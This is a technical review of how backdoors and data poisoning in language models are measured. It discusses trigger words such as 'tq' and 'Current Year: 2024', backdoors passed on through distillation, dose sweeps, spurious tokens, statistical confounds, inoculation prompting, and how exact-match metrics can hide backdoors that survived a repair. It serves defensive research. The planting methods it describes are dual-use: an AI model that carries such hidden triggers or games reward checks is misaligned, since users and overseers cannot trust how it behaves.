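If clean data works by breaking the link between the task and the behaviour, it should work best when it closely resembles the poisoned task. The researchers tested this by replacing the clean examples. The percentages in the table show how often Qwen3-8B produced the behaviour when the trigger was present.

| Experiment | Clean data | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| German | Number lists | 33.6% |
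| German | Half number lists, half general instructions | 28.4% or 10.4% |
| German | General instructions | 0% |
| Bird names | Modern names of the same birds | 60.1% |
| Bird names | Names from the same book still in use | 39.8% |
| Bird names | General instructions | At most 0.5% |
| Reward hacking | The model's answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| Reward hacking | Alpaca, a set of general instructions | 9.7% |
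| Reward hacking | School mathematics problems | 6.0% |

With half-and-half data, the rate was 28.4% when the original model had answered the general instructions and 10.4% when the answers came with the dataset. The researchers don't explain this difference.

General instructions had no effect in the German and bird experiments but had a small effect with reward hacking. This is expected if resemblance matters, because the reward-hacking tasks are also short, ordinary requests, such as writing a poem or a function. The mathematics problems gave a rate no higher than training on the poison alone.

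This complicates the choice of a reference model. To test whether a group of suspicious examples caused a backdoor, an evaluator might train a model on those examples mixed with whatever instruction data is at hand. If that model shows no backdoor, the examples could still be the cause, since the original training set may have contained better-matched clean data. A more reliable comparison is a model trained for the same number of steps on the original data with only the suspicious examples removed.

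### A regression model of the effect

The researchers explain homeopathic learning with ridge regression, which fits data while keeping the coefficients small. In their version, n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The student takes the values of b_task and b_trigger that minimise

n_p·(1 − b_task − b_trigger)² + (a + q·n_c)·b_task² + c·b_trigger²

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The constants a and c are penalties for moving away from the original model, measured in examples. The number q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data with exactly the same task. Clean examples appear only in the middle term, where they increase the penalty for tying the behaviour to the task.

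Chat prompts contain the name Michael but no number task, so only b_trigger affects the answers to them. Its value at the minimum, called L, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the fraction of the teacher's trait that the student shows on a chat prompt with the trigger. The crucial assumption is that a is much smaller than c. The task shapes the whole prompt and reply, while the trigger is only a name, so a smaller change to the network is enough to tie the behaviour to the task. The researchers use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrations, which gives these values:

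| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | q | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.25 |

This simple formula reproduces several findings. L rises with clean data of the right kind and doesn't change with unrelated data. L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), so too few poisoned examples can't produce a backdoor however much clean data is added. If the total is fixed, L peaks at an intermediate mixture.

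Nobody estimated the two constants from the experiments, so the only evidence is the shapes of the curves, which fit imperfectly. The peak should come at a poisoned fraction of √q/(1 + √q), which is 50% if the clean task is identical. The observed peaks at 30% and 35% would require a q of about 0.2 to 0.3, even though the clean examples were the same kind of request with different numbers. L also seems to climb much faster than the German rate. One student with 5,000 clean lists reached a rate of at most 14%, while L was 0.63. This doesn't contradict the researchers' assumption, which is only that the rate increases with L, but the formula can't predict the rate itself.

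The mathematical model does not account for some other results. With poisoned examples alone, L cannot exceed a/(a + c), which is 3% with these constants. But Gemma answered Michael in German 10% to 30% of the time after training on 50,000 poisoned lists, and every time after training on 200,000. Adding the name after the teacher had written the lists also made a difference. Training Qwen on 30,000 such lists without clean data produced rates of 28% to 70%.

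The formula also leaves out the mechanics of training. Models learn from small batches of examples, and with 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, the backdoor appeared only when batches averaged roughly one or more poisoned examples. Gemma never learned the German backdoor with plain gradient descent, which lacks the adaptive step sizes of the usual training method. The researchers call the regression a simplified hypothesis, which seems right. The identification problem exists whatever the details of the model, but a ≪ c is an assumption about neural networks that these experiments support only indirectly.

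### Did the backdoor come from the teacher or the prompts?

In distillation, a backdoored teacher and a poisoned set of prompts are both possible sources. Sumit and colleagues trained their students on 3,000 prompts, of which 150 contained the trigger "tq". The distilled students learned from the teacher's answers and also from the probabilities it gave to each possible next token. To separate the sources, the researchers trained reference models that each lacked one ingredient:

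- The no-teacher students saw the same prompts with the trigger in the same places. Their clean prompts had answers written by people, and their triggered prompts had the fixed refusal.
- The text-only students saw the teacher's answers but not its probabilities.
- The zero-contamination students had a backdoored teacher but no triggered prompts.

The next table gives the selectivity of each kind of student, averaged over three runs. The text-only students exist for only two of the six conditions.

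| Family | Trigger position in training | Distilled | Text only | No teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | End | 0.513 | 0.398 | 0.013 |
| Llama | End | 0.910 | – | 0.886 |
| Gemma | End | 0.805 | – | 0.771 |
| Qwen | Random | −0.026 | – | −0.012 |
| Llama | Random | 0.190 | 0.108 | 0.030 |
| Gemma | Random | 0.537 | – | 0.098 |

For Llama and Gemma students with the trigger at the end, 150 poisoned examples taught nearly the whole backdoor. The Llama results also support this, because the students had nearly the same selectivity (0.912, 0.909 and 0.910) even though their three teachers' selectivities were very different (0.61, 0.09 and 0.19). If the students had copied their teachers' responses to other strings, their selectivities would have differed too.

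The Qwen students needed both the teacher and the triggered prompts to learn the backdoor. Without a teacher, they refused about 10% of the time after "tq", no more often than after the control strings, while the distilled students refused 95% of the time. The zero-contamination students had the same teachers but no triggered prompts, and their selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family and for both trigger positions. Similarly, neither kind of number list was sufficient on its own in the German experiment.

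Qwen students that saw only the teacher's text recovered about three quarters of the gap between no teacher and full distillation, and refused after "tq" 62% of the time. Their 150 triggered prompts were paired with the same refusal as the no-teacher students' prompts, so the improvement must come from the other 2,850 answers, none of which responds to the trigger.

This result is strange if the teacher's role was to pass on its backdoor. Sumit and colleagues suggest that the students found the teacher's style easier to learn than human-written text. The average training loss, a measure of how badly a student predicts its training text, was 0.6 to 1.0 on the teacher's answers and 1.9 to 2.1 on the human ones. Easier text may have left the students more capacity to learn from the few poisoned examples. To test this, they propose rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style.

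Another reference model would test this more directly. A Qwen teacher without a backdoor could answer the 2,850 clean prompts, and the 150 triggered prompts could be paired with the fixed refusal. If students trained on this data learned the backdoor just as well, the original teacher's backdoor would have contributed nothing through the text it generated. Hidden signals in the clean answers seem unlikely to have taught the backdoor, because subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, and these students were smaller than their teachers.

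When the trigger appeared at random positions, the teacher raised selectivity by 0.439 in Gemma and 0.160 in Llama. Sumit and colleagues think a student can learn a trigger at the end from 150 examples alone because its surroundings are always the same, whereas a trigger inside the instruction has different surroundings in each one. This fits the Llama and Gemma results, but they acknowledge that their design does not establish it. They also cannot say why only Qwen needed help with the trigger at the end. Its student had half a billion parameters and the others about a billion, but the families also differ in their earlier training.

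### How many poisoned examples does it take?

A dose sweep varies the amount of poison and measures the behaviour at each level. If poisoned examples taught the model the trigger, adding more of them should usually strengthen its response to the trigger relative to the controls. Sumit and colleagues ran a dose sweep on the Qwen students with 0, 60, 150 and 300 triggered prompts among the 3,000. The table shows the percentage of refusals after the trigger and, in brackets, after the controls.

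| Triggered prompts | "tq" at the end | "tq" at random positions | The "regulatory climate" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 (0.1) | 2.4 (2.8) | 0.0 (0.3) |
| 60 | 7.0 (6.3) | 7.2 (7.9) | 32.8 (20.0) |
| 150 | 95.0 (43.7) | 16.1 (18.6) | 96.0 (56.1) |
| 300 | 97.9 (44.4) | 34.9 (34.3) | 98.7 (60.8) |

In the middle column, refusals after the trigger rose from 2.4% to 34.9%, and refusals after the control strings rose equally. Without the controls, this would look like the students learning the trigger step by step. At the highest dose, they also refused 19.7% of prompts with nothing added. The poison had taught them to refuse more, especially after odd strings, but not to recognise "tq".

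With the trigger at the end, the backdoor appeared somewhere between 60 and 150 examples. The sentence took effect earlier but less selectively. At 60 examples, its selectivity was already 0.129, compared with 0.008 for "tq".

These training sets were all the same size, so the sweep can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the data. The difference matters for real models. Anthropic points out that training data grows with model size, so experiments that poison a fixed percentage of the data include amounts of poison that would probably never exist in practice.

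In the German experiments, Gemma answered Michael in German up to 92% of the time when 2,500 of 100,000 lists were poisoned, but never when 750 of 30,000 were, although both shares are 2.5%. The larger set also meant more training steps, so the number of poisoned lists may not be the only cause of the difference. If a model rarely shows the behaviour in a small pilot, it may still show it often when trained on a larger dataset with the same percentage of poisoned lists.

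### A single token as an accidental trigger

Ordinary datasets can contain features that accompany one label by accident, such as leftover web markup, template phrases or metadata. To imitate this, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, inserted a date at a random place in every training text of one class, left the other class unchanged, and fine-tuned a classifier with LoRA. They then inserted the date into all 25,000 test texts, whatever their class. The table shows how many texts each model assigned to each class.

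| Model | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without inserted dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date accompanied class 0 in training | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date accompanied class 1 in training | 512 | 24,488 |

The top row is a clean-model comparison, and it shows that dates alone don't push a classifier towards one class. In the other two models, the date overrode almost everything else in the text. Since it pushed them towards opposite classes, the association in the training data must be the cause.

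The researchers planted these dates, so the experiment doesn't show how often real datasets contain such a token. It also doesn't show how specific the trigger was. The other class had no insertions during training, so "any inserted date" or even "any out-of-place token" would have fitted the data just as well as the exact date. Inserting country names or markup into these models' test texts would distinguish these rules.

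This is another identification problem, but with the opposite outcome from the German experiment. The name Michael had no effect until clean data ruled out the task, whereas the date displaced the content of the text. Mateos Salles (2026) offers an explanation in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, a thesis that extends this work. An inserted token changes the model's internal representation in much the same way every time, so even a very small adapter can exploit it. Judging the content requires many different features, and once the token predicts the label, learning them reduces the training error very little.

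Mateos Salles presents this as a consistent set of assumptions, not a proof. The assumptions suggest a common principle for the two experiments: when several features could explain the training labels, the model relies most on the one that is easiest to use, which may not be the one the designer calls the trigger.

Tests can easily understate this kind of reliance. In most of their experiments, Mateos Salles and colleagues compared accuracy on clean texts with accuracy on texts where the tokens appeared in the same class as in training. For one 8-billion-parameter Llama model on film reviews, the tokens raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. But a helpful token can barely raise the accuracy of a model that already classifies nearly all reviews correctly. Finding out whether the token can override the content requires putting it into texts of the opposite class, as in the table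 above.

An evaluator with access to the training data can look for such tokens before training. Mateos Salles and colleagues define a token t as spurious for a label y if the conditional entropy

H(y | t) = −Σ p(y | t) · log₂ p(y | t)

is much lower than for other tokens. With two equally common labels, an uninformative token has an entropy of 1 bit, and a token that always accompanies one label has 0. A token found in 100 texts, 95 of them with the same label, has about 0.29 bits. In the clean datasets they examined, most tokens that occurred in at least 50 texts had high entropy, so a planted date would stand out.

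A token can have low entropy without being spurious in the ordinary sense, since "awful" also predicts a negative film review. The measure also considers one token at a time, so it would miss a trigger made of common words, such as the form of question that taught Tülu 3 to contradict its users.

Cleaning the training text only partly solves the problem. When Mateos Salles and colleagues had language models paraphrase the training data, the share of predictions that an inserted token could manipulate fell from 50.1% to 18.8%. Paraphrasing mostly removed markup and stray punctuation but often kept dates and country names, presumably because they looked like part of the meaning. In eight configurations where more than 75% of the tokens survived, inserting these tokens still manipulated between 62.4% and 85.2% of predictions.

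## How can models be compared when some learned the behaviour more strongly?

Suppose one backdoored model shows the target behaviour on 95% of prompts with its trigger and 19% of prompts with a near miss, while another shows it on 40% and 8%. The first model responds to near misses more than twice as often, but it also responds to its trigger more than twice as often. In both models the near miss works a fifth as often as the trigger, so the difference in near-miss rates may have nothing to do with how precisely either model learned its trigger.

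The source rate (not a standard term) is how often a model shows the behaviour in the condition where it learned it. For a planted trigger, this is the attack success rate (ASR) on new prompts that have the trigger in its training position and format. An ASR measured any other way can be lower. For example, the Llama students' ASR fell by about ten points when the format changed slightly.

### Removing the source rate from a correlation

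The source rate can confound patterns across many models. Say an evaluator trains 50 models with different triggers, tests each on one near miss, and finds more leakage where the near miss is more similar to the trigger. This does not by itself show that models confuse similar strings, because triggers made of common words might be easier to learn and also more similar to their near misses. Similarity and leakage would then rise together even if similarity had no effect.

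A partial correlation removes the part that the source rate explains. With similarity x, leakage y and source rate z, it is

r(x, y | z) = ( r_xy − r_xz · r_yz ) / √( (1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²) )

Suppose the correlation is 0.60 between similarity and leakage, 0.70 between similarity and the source rate, and 0.80 between leakage and the source rate. Then

r(x, y | z) = (0.60 − 0.56) / √(0.51 × 0.36) ≈ 0.09

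The source rate alone would produce a correlation of 0.56 between similarity and leakage, so almost nothing is left for similarity to explain. The remaining correlation can also be calculated by fitting two straight lines that predict similarity and leakage from the source rate, then correlating their errors. Because the lines are straight, the method removes only a linear relationship. If leakage stays near zero until the source rate reaches 80% and then climbs steeply, some of the confounding will remain.

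### A noisy source rate leaves a false effect

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator knows each source rate exactly. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows the effect of measurement error using simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools over 120 summer days. Hot weather causes both, and their correlation is 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduces it only to 0.33, because the ratings are a poor measure of temperature. The analysis with the ratings produced a false link in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

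The quality of such a measure is its reliability, the share of the variation in measured values that comes from real differences. Suppose the source rates in the similarity example have a reliability of 0.7. Noise shrinks their correlations with other variables by a factor of √0.7 ≈ 0.84, so the evaluator sees 0.59 and 0.67 instead of 0.70 and 0.80. The partial correlation becomes

(0.60 − 0.39) / √(0.657 × 0.552) ≈ 0.35

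With 50 models, 0.35 is statistically significant and 0.09 is not. The evaluator would report that similarity predicts leakage "after controlling for the source rate", although nearly all of the effect comes from the part of the source rate that the measurements missed.

An evaluator can easily end up with a reliability of 0.7. Suppose the true source rates vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the evaluator tests each model on 40 independent prompts. The sampling error is then about 6.3 points, and the reliability is 10² / (10² + 6.3²) ≈ 0.71. With 400 prompts per model, the reliability would be 0.96 and the partial correlation would fall to 0.14.

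Testing more models does not help. Westfall and Yarkoni found that the rate of false positives rises with the sample size, because leftover confounding is easier to detect in a larger sample. They recommend structural equation models, which account for measurement error. In a case this simple, the evaluator can divide the two noisy correlations by √0.7, which restores 0.70 and 0.80 and therefore 0.09. That requires an estimate of the reliability, which the evaluator can get by measuring every source rate on each half of the prompts and comparing the results.

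### When adjustment gives the wrong answer

Sometimes the source rate is part of the effect under study. When Sumit and colleagues raised the number of poisoned prompts from 60 to 150, their Qwen students refused far more often after "tq" and also after the control strings. If the question is whether more poison causes more leakage, stronger learning is one way it does so, and adjusting for the source rate would remove that part of the effect. If the question is whether more poison makes models worse at telling the trigger from other strings, the strength of learning is a confound. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* points out that the question, not the data, determines whether a variable is a confound.

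*Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mistake can exaggerate or reverse an effect, although researchers often assume it only makes the effect look smaller. In the paper's simulated study, more education raises the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall. Adjusting for smoking raises the estimate to 13 points, because education makes people less likely to smoke and the adjusted estimate leaves out that benefit.

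Decoys could produce the same result in a backdoor. Suppose, using invented figures, that adding decoys to the training data raises the source rate by 20 points, that each of those points adds half a point of leakage, and that the decoys also directly lower leakage by 12 points. Their total effect on leakage is 10 − 12 = −2 points, but an analysis that holds the source rate constant would give −12. The total is the change in leakage from adding decoys to a training set, while the −12 measures how much the decoys sharpen the trigger, apart from raising the source rate.

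Even the second figure can be wrong if something else, such as how readily a model refuses in general, affects both the source rate and leakage. If two models have the same source rate but one had less poison, that one probably refuses more readily anyway, so it will also refuse more after control strings. Comparing the two would make extra poison appear to reduce leakage.

Adjustment also helps little when most models are near the ceiling. The models trained with "tq" at the end all had average source rates of at least 95%, and such small differences are a poor basis for explaining their very different control rates. One model may also have learned the behaviour more strongly than another even though both have a source rate of 100%.

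With only a few models, the result is too imprecise to be useful. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) examines a similar question about social bias, namely whether models that associate certain surnames with elite status also score otherwise identical profiles higher when they carry those surnames. Across eight models the correlation was 0.201, which the paper describes as imprecise. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval from −0.59 to 0.79, which includes a strong relationship in either direction. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.065 over 80 combinations of surname pair and model, but these still come from only eight models. For a partial correlation of 0.09 over eight models, the interval would be −0.71 to 0.79.

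An evaluator also cannot justify dropping the source rate from the analysis by showing that its correlation with leakage is not significant. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* quotes medical studies that dismissed possible confounders for this reason. With eight models, even a correlation of 0.70 would narrowly miss significance.

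### Training models to the same source rate

An evaluator who trains the models can try to make the source rates equal by changing the amount of poison or by stopping each model's training when it reaches a chosen rate. This avoids assuming a straight-line relationship. But matching is still a form of adjustment, so it has the same problem when the source rate is part of the effect. The matched models will also differ in how much poison they saw or how long they trained.

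The evaluator must then show that the rates are equal. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, because a small test often misses real differences. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* used such a test to show that inoculation prompting had the same effect on two kinds of pretrained model to within 3 percentage points. If two models both score exactly 90%, ruling out a difference of more than 3 points takes about 540 prompts per model.

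*Don't Inoculate Everything* changed the source rate directly, although its purpose was to weaken a trigger. Its models learned an unwanted trait under an inoculation prompt, and the researchers replaced up to half of the bad answers under that prompt with clean ones. The trait then weakened under the prompt, roughly in line with the share of bad answers left. Lowering the source rate did not reduce average leakage under other prompts, which stayed stable, though the effect varied between the six setups. Leakage was already low, so the result may not hold for models that leak heavily.

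### Differences and ratios

Selectivity is the source rate A, measured after the trigger, minus the mean control rate C̄. It can't exceed A, so a model with a low source rate can't score high. The ratio version, 1 − C̄/A, can be high even when A is low, but it assumes that leakage is proportional to the source rate, so that a model with half the source rate would also respond half as often to the controls.

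Sumit and colleagues calculated both measures, and the two matched on whether selectivity rose or fell from teacher to student in 17 of 18 cases. The size of a difference can still depend on the measure, as the average rates for two groups of models with randomly placed triggers show. The last column is 1 − (C̄ − B)/(A − B), which subtracts B, the refusal rate with nothing added, from both C̄ and A before dividing.

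| Model | "tq" | Controls | Nothing added | Difference | Ratio | Ratio without base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen teacher | 96.3% | 51.4% | 2.2% | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Llama student | 47.4% | 28.4% | 8.1% | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The Qwen teachers are more than twice as selective as the Llama students when selectivity is measured by the difference, but the two are equally selective when it is measured by the ratio. Under the ratio, the students differ only in having learned the backdoor less well. The control rates themselves show how often a harmless string will cause a refusal, but the ratio is a fairer measure of whether a model can tell "tq" from other strings.

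The ratio is unreliable when the source rate is low. A model that refuses 2% of the time after the trigger and 1% after the controls scores 0.50, more than either group in the table, but a handful of refusals could change that score substantially. The ratio also assumes that leakage rises in proportion to the source rate, which can be false. In the experiment with diluted inoculation prompts, expression of the trait under the training prompt fell by up to about half, while leakage hardly changed. Dividing leakage by the source rate would make the most diluted models look about twice as leaky as the others.

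### Three rates reported together

Evaluators can avoid choosing a formula by publishing the separate rates. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, do this for a method that replaces the usual inoculation prompt with a new token. They train the token's meaning while the rest of the model stays frozen, then fine-tune the model on bad examples with the token as the system prompt, and then delete the token so that users cannot type it.

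They fine-tuned three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on several tasks. In one task, the training answers gave reckless advice about extreme sports but also included some history of the sport, which is a habit worth keeping. Africa and Holmes report three measures:

- The trigger rate is the share of misaligned answers to eight general questions when the system prompt is the English inoculation prompt or a close variant of it.
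- Leakage is the average danger, on a scale from 0 to 1, of advice about extreme sports under prompts that do not ask for danger.
- Retention is the share of answers about extreme sports that include some history when the system prompt is neutral or absent.

These results are for the Qwen model. Stratified inoculation, the method from *Don't Inoculate Everything*, adds clean examples under varied prompts. GRAFT stores what the model learns from the bad examples in separate weights and then deletes those weights.

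| Method | Trigger rate | Leakage | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 54.2% | 0.887 | 89.7% |
| Ordinary inoculation prompt | 43.9% | 0.285 | 19.3% |
| Stratified inoculation | 32.1% | 0.137 | 96.2% |
| GRAFT | 0.0% | 0.084 | 89.2% |
| New token | 0.1% | 0.119 | 98.5% |

Retention helps to explain the leakage figures. The ordinary inoculation prompt cut leakage by two thirds, but the model also stopped including history in most answers. It had tied everything it learned to the prompt, the effect that *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* describes. With the new token, leakage was even lower and the model kept including history, so a general failure to use what the model had learned can't explain the low leakage.

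Stratified inoculation and the new token can be compared without adjustment, because the comparison concerns the behaviour that users of the finished models would encounter. The new token reduced the trigger rate to almost zero without raising leakage or lowering retention. On OLMo, another of the three models, retention was only about 49% with either method.

It is harder to say whether models that learned the trait more strongly also leak more. On every task, Africa and Holmes compared six training methods, including stratified inoculation with more clean examples and a control with an untrained token. For extreme sports, the rank correlation between trigger rate and leakage in their published averages is 1.00 for Qwen, 0.60 for Gemma and 0.26 for OLMo. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values, and the perfect score for Qwen depends on small gaps. Five of its six leakage values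 lie between 0.084 and 0.137, and two of them differ by 0.003.

For some methods, the trigger rate is also not a source rate. The models with the new token learned the trait under that token, not under an English sentence. Restoring the deleted token raised their danger scores by 0.52 to 0.55 above those of the original models, so they had learned the trait well. Their trigger rates were only 0.1% to 5.6%, so using those rates to measure strength would wrongly suggest that they had barely learned it. The model without inoculation, by contrast, learned the trait with no special prompt, so part of its "leakage" is really its source rate.

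Africa and Holmes report rank correlations between leakage and how far fine-tuning had shifted each model's internal state in a reckless direction when it had no system prompt. Each correlation compares six methods on one combination of model and task, and the values for the six combinations ranged from 0.49 to 0.94. If the order were random, a correlation of at least 0.94 would occur in under 1% of cases, and one of at least 0.49 in about 18%. All six correlations are positive, which is some evidence of a real relationship, but they are not independent tests because the same methods appear in each.

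Africa and Holmes conclude that leakage comes from the learning that the training prompt failed to absorb. Their correlations fit this explanation, but they would also arise if some methods taught the trait more strongly in every condition. Separating the two explanations would require every model's danger score in its own training condition, and even then a partial correlation over six methods would be far too imprecise. Restoring the token supports their explanation better than the correlations do, because it shows directly that a model can learn a trait strongly and leak little.

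### How much could chance explain?

Sumit and colleagues sampled eight answers to each version of 120 instructions, so each rate for a single model is based on 960 answers. Answers to the same instruction are correlated, because a model that refuses an instruction once will probably refuse it again. If that correlation is 0.5 (an invented figure), the 960 answers carry as much information as 960 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) ≈ 213 independent answers. At a refusal rate of 50%, the standard error is then 3.4 percentage points instead of 1.6.

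To allow for this, Sumit and colleagues use a bootstrap. They draw 120 instructions at random from the original 120, with repeats allowed, and recalculate selectivity. They do this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In each draw, they keep all eight versions of an instruction and all its answers together. An instruction that makes refusals more likely whatever string follows it raises both A and C̄, so most of its effect cancels when its versions stay together.

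These intervals show how much the results might vary with other instructions, but not with another training run. The three teachers per condition give some idea of the variation between training runs, and Sumit and colleagues also trained three students per teacher for Qwen and Llama. The standard deviation of selectivity among students of the same teacher averaged 0.012 to 0.087.

With the trigger at the end, all three Llama students were more selective than their teachers, and the bootstrap interval for each gain was above zero. The average gain was 0.616, with a standard deviation of 0.275 across the three runs, which gives a standard 95% interval of about −0.07 to 1.30. So there is strong evidence that these three students improved, but much weaker evidence about what the next run would do. For Qwen, the average gain was 0.508 with a standard deviation of 0.060, and the same calculation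 gives an interval of 0.36 to 0.66.

Searching for an unknown trigger adds another source of error, because the evaluator picks the best of many candidates. Bullwinkel and colleagues scan text extracted from a model for the word sequences that behave most like triggers, and Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens on some 150 prompts. At the usual 5% threshold, 24,000 tokens with no effect would produce about 1,200 false alarms. Even if every token had a true success rate of 53%, the best would score about 70% on 150 prompts by luck. Dividing the threshold by the number of candidates corrects for the false alarms, and retesting the best candidate on new prompts gives a success rate that isn't inflated by luck in the first test.

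### Random targets make the false-alarm rate exact

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses backdoors to catch developers who train on a benchmark's test questions, and its risk of a false alarm can be calculated exactly without knowing anything about the model. Before publishing the benchmark, its owners add several trigger phrases to some questions and assign each phrase a randomly chosen answer, which may be right or wrong. A model that trained on the published questions will tend to choose those answers when it sees the phrases.

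Testing one trigger is not enough to show that a model has a backdoor. A model that always answers "A" when its confidence is low would appear to have one whenever the random target is "A", which happens one time in ten with ten options. In a test with a single trigger, two of five clean models matched the target.

With B triggers and K possible answers, Cheng and colleagues find the model's most common answer to the questions with each trigger and count how many of these match the targets. A clean model's answers can't depend on the random draw, so each trigger matches with probability 1/K, independently of the others. The chance of at least τ matches is

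P(matches ≥ τ) = Σ from i = τ to B of C(B, i) · (1/K)^i · (1 − 1/K)^(B−i)

where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i triggers out of B. For seven matches out of eight with ten options, this is 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 7.3 × 10⁻⁷, or less than one in a million. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned five models on a ten-option benchmark with eight triggers, each model matched at least seven targets, while none of the clean versions matched more than one. Their weakest result with eight triggers was four matches, on a set of open-ended instructions. The formula gives 0.50% for that, although the paper prints 5.02%.

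The design also partly tests selectivity. A model that gave the same answer after any odd phrase could match only the triggers that shared that target, so a model must tell the phrases apart to match nearly all the targets. The design does not test near misses of each phrase, so a model could match all eight targets and still respond to paraphrases.

The calculation is exact only because the testers drew the targets at random before training any model on them. An evaluator who receives a model with a suspected backdoor can't do this. Researchers who plant their own backdoors can do it by giving each trigger a randomly chosen target behaviour instead of the same refusal.

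## What output should count as the target behaviour?

Cheng and colleagues could count matches exactly because every answer was one of ten options. Most backdoors have a less clear-cut target behaviour, such as refusing or giving harmful advice, so the evaluator needs a rule for deciding whether the model showed it. Five possible rules follow, with the errors each can cause.

| Rule | What it can miss | What it can count wrongly |
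|---|---|---|
| The reply contains one rare token | The token spelled in another way | A token the model copied from the prompt |
| The reply contains an exact sentence | The same refusal in other words | Very little, if clean models never use the sentence |
| A classifier identifies the language | A switch partway through the reply | A translation or quotation the user asked for |
| The text has high perplexity (gibberish) | One word repeated endlessly, which is easy to predict | Code, rare names or another language |
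| A language model judges the reply | Cases outside the judge's criteria | Harmless replies that mention a dangerous topic |

### Refusals in other words

Mansurov and colleagues trained teacher models that refuse triggered prompts with one fixed sentence. The student models never saw a triggered prompt paired with this refusal. Some students learned from text their teacher wrote, and others from the probabilities it gave to each possible next token. The researchers first counted replies that contained the exact sentence, and every student scored 0.0% with every trigger.

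Another language model, gpt-4o-mini, then judged whether each reply was a refusal. The table shows the percentage of replies judged to be refusals for students trained on general instructions. The trigger is three common words ("name", "difference" and "many") scattered through the prompt. The last column is calculated from the published differences.

| Student | Before distillation, with trigger | Taught by text, with trigger | Taught by probabilities, with trigger | Taught by probabilities, no trigger |
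|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 85.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 | 4.5 |

The exact-match score was about right for the students taught by text. Across all four triggers and both kinds of training data, they refused 1.72% of triggered prompts, slightly less than the 2.19% of the original models. It was badly wrong for the students taught by probabilities, which refused 20.47% on average. (These students also gave the exact sentence a much lower log-probability than their teachers did.)

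Looser text matching did not solve the problem. Ignoring case and punctuation made no difference, and searching for "I'm sorry" missed some refusals and counted some replies that were not refusals. The judge agreed with exact matching to within one percentage point on the teachers, which use the fixed sentence. It also agreed with human labels on 49 of 50 replies.

Many of the students' refusals were excuses. Some students claimed not to understand the question, especially when the three scattered words made it ungrammatical. One student declined to write a database query containing "BadMagic", saying that this was not a valid keyword. Mansurov and colleagues conclude that the students had learned an invented explanation along with the refusal. But a student that had become generally warier of strange input would give the same replies. The original models rarely refused these prompts, so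 the strings alone don't explain the refusals. Still, only control strings could show whether the students were responding to these triggers in particular.

Exact matching worked much better for Sumit and colleagues, whose Qwen student models had the fixed sentence in 150 of their training examples. It suits models trained directly on the sentence, but is risky for models that learned the behaviour indirectly or were later modified.

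### Measuring a repair

Exact matching can also make a failed repair look successful. One researcher trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give a fixed refusal beginning "I am sorry" whenever the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". The researcher then tried to remove the backdoor with a published method that switches off the attention heads (components that pass information between positions in a text) that contribute most to it. With 32 heads off, Llama's attack success rate (ASR) by exact matching fell from 99.6% to 65.2%. But 58 of its 256 replies now contained a variant such as "We are sorry". When a language model classified the replies by content, the ASR was still about 99%.

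The second method subtracts a vector from the model's internal activations at one layer. At the layer where Llama's ASR was lowest, 69.5% of its replies were the fixed refusal with "Sorry" in place of "I am sorry". The researcher argues that a low ASR shows only that the model has stopped producing one phrase, and proposes measuring whether good answers have returned:

behavioural ASR = 1 − G_after / G_expected

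G_after is the share of triggered prompts that get a good answer after the repair. G_expected is the share that would get one if the trigger had no effect. For Llama these were 30.47% and 65.63%, so the behavioural ASR was 53.6%. The second method had removed 95% of Llama's backdoor and 75% of Qwen's by the usual measure, but 46% and 28% by the new one. The choice of measure also affects the repair, since subtracting the vector at layer 11 of Llama instead of layer 20 produced about ten times as many good answers.

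The new measure attributes any loss of quality to the backdoor, even when the backdoor didn't cause it. Suppose a repair removes the backdoor but damages the model, so that it answers 40% of prompts well with or without the trigger. If G_expected is 65%, the behavioural ASR is 38%, although the trigger now does nothing. Replacing G_expected with the repaired model's own score on untriggered prompts would give 0%. An evaluator needs both comparisons, because comparing with G_expected detects a damaged model, while comparing with the untriggered score detects a surviving trigger. The researcher also tested untriggered prompts and found that switching off heads made those answers worse too.

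### What a judge's errors do to a comparison

Suppose a judge misses a share m of the replies that show the target behaviour and wrongly counts a share f of those that don't. If the true rate is p, the measured rate is

(1 − m)·p + f·(1 − p)

If m and f are the same for triggered and control prompts, then

measured difference = (1 − m − f) · (true difference)

A judge of this kind makes the trigger's effect look smaller but can't create an effect where none exists.

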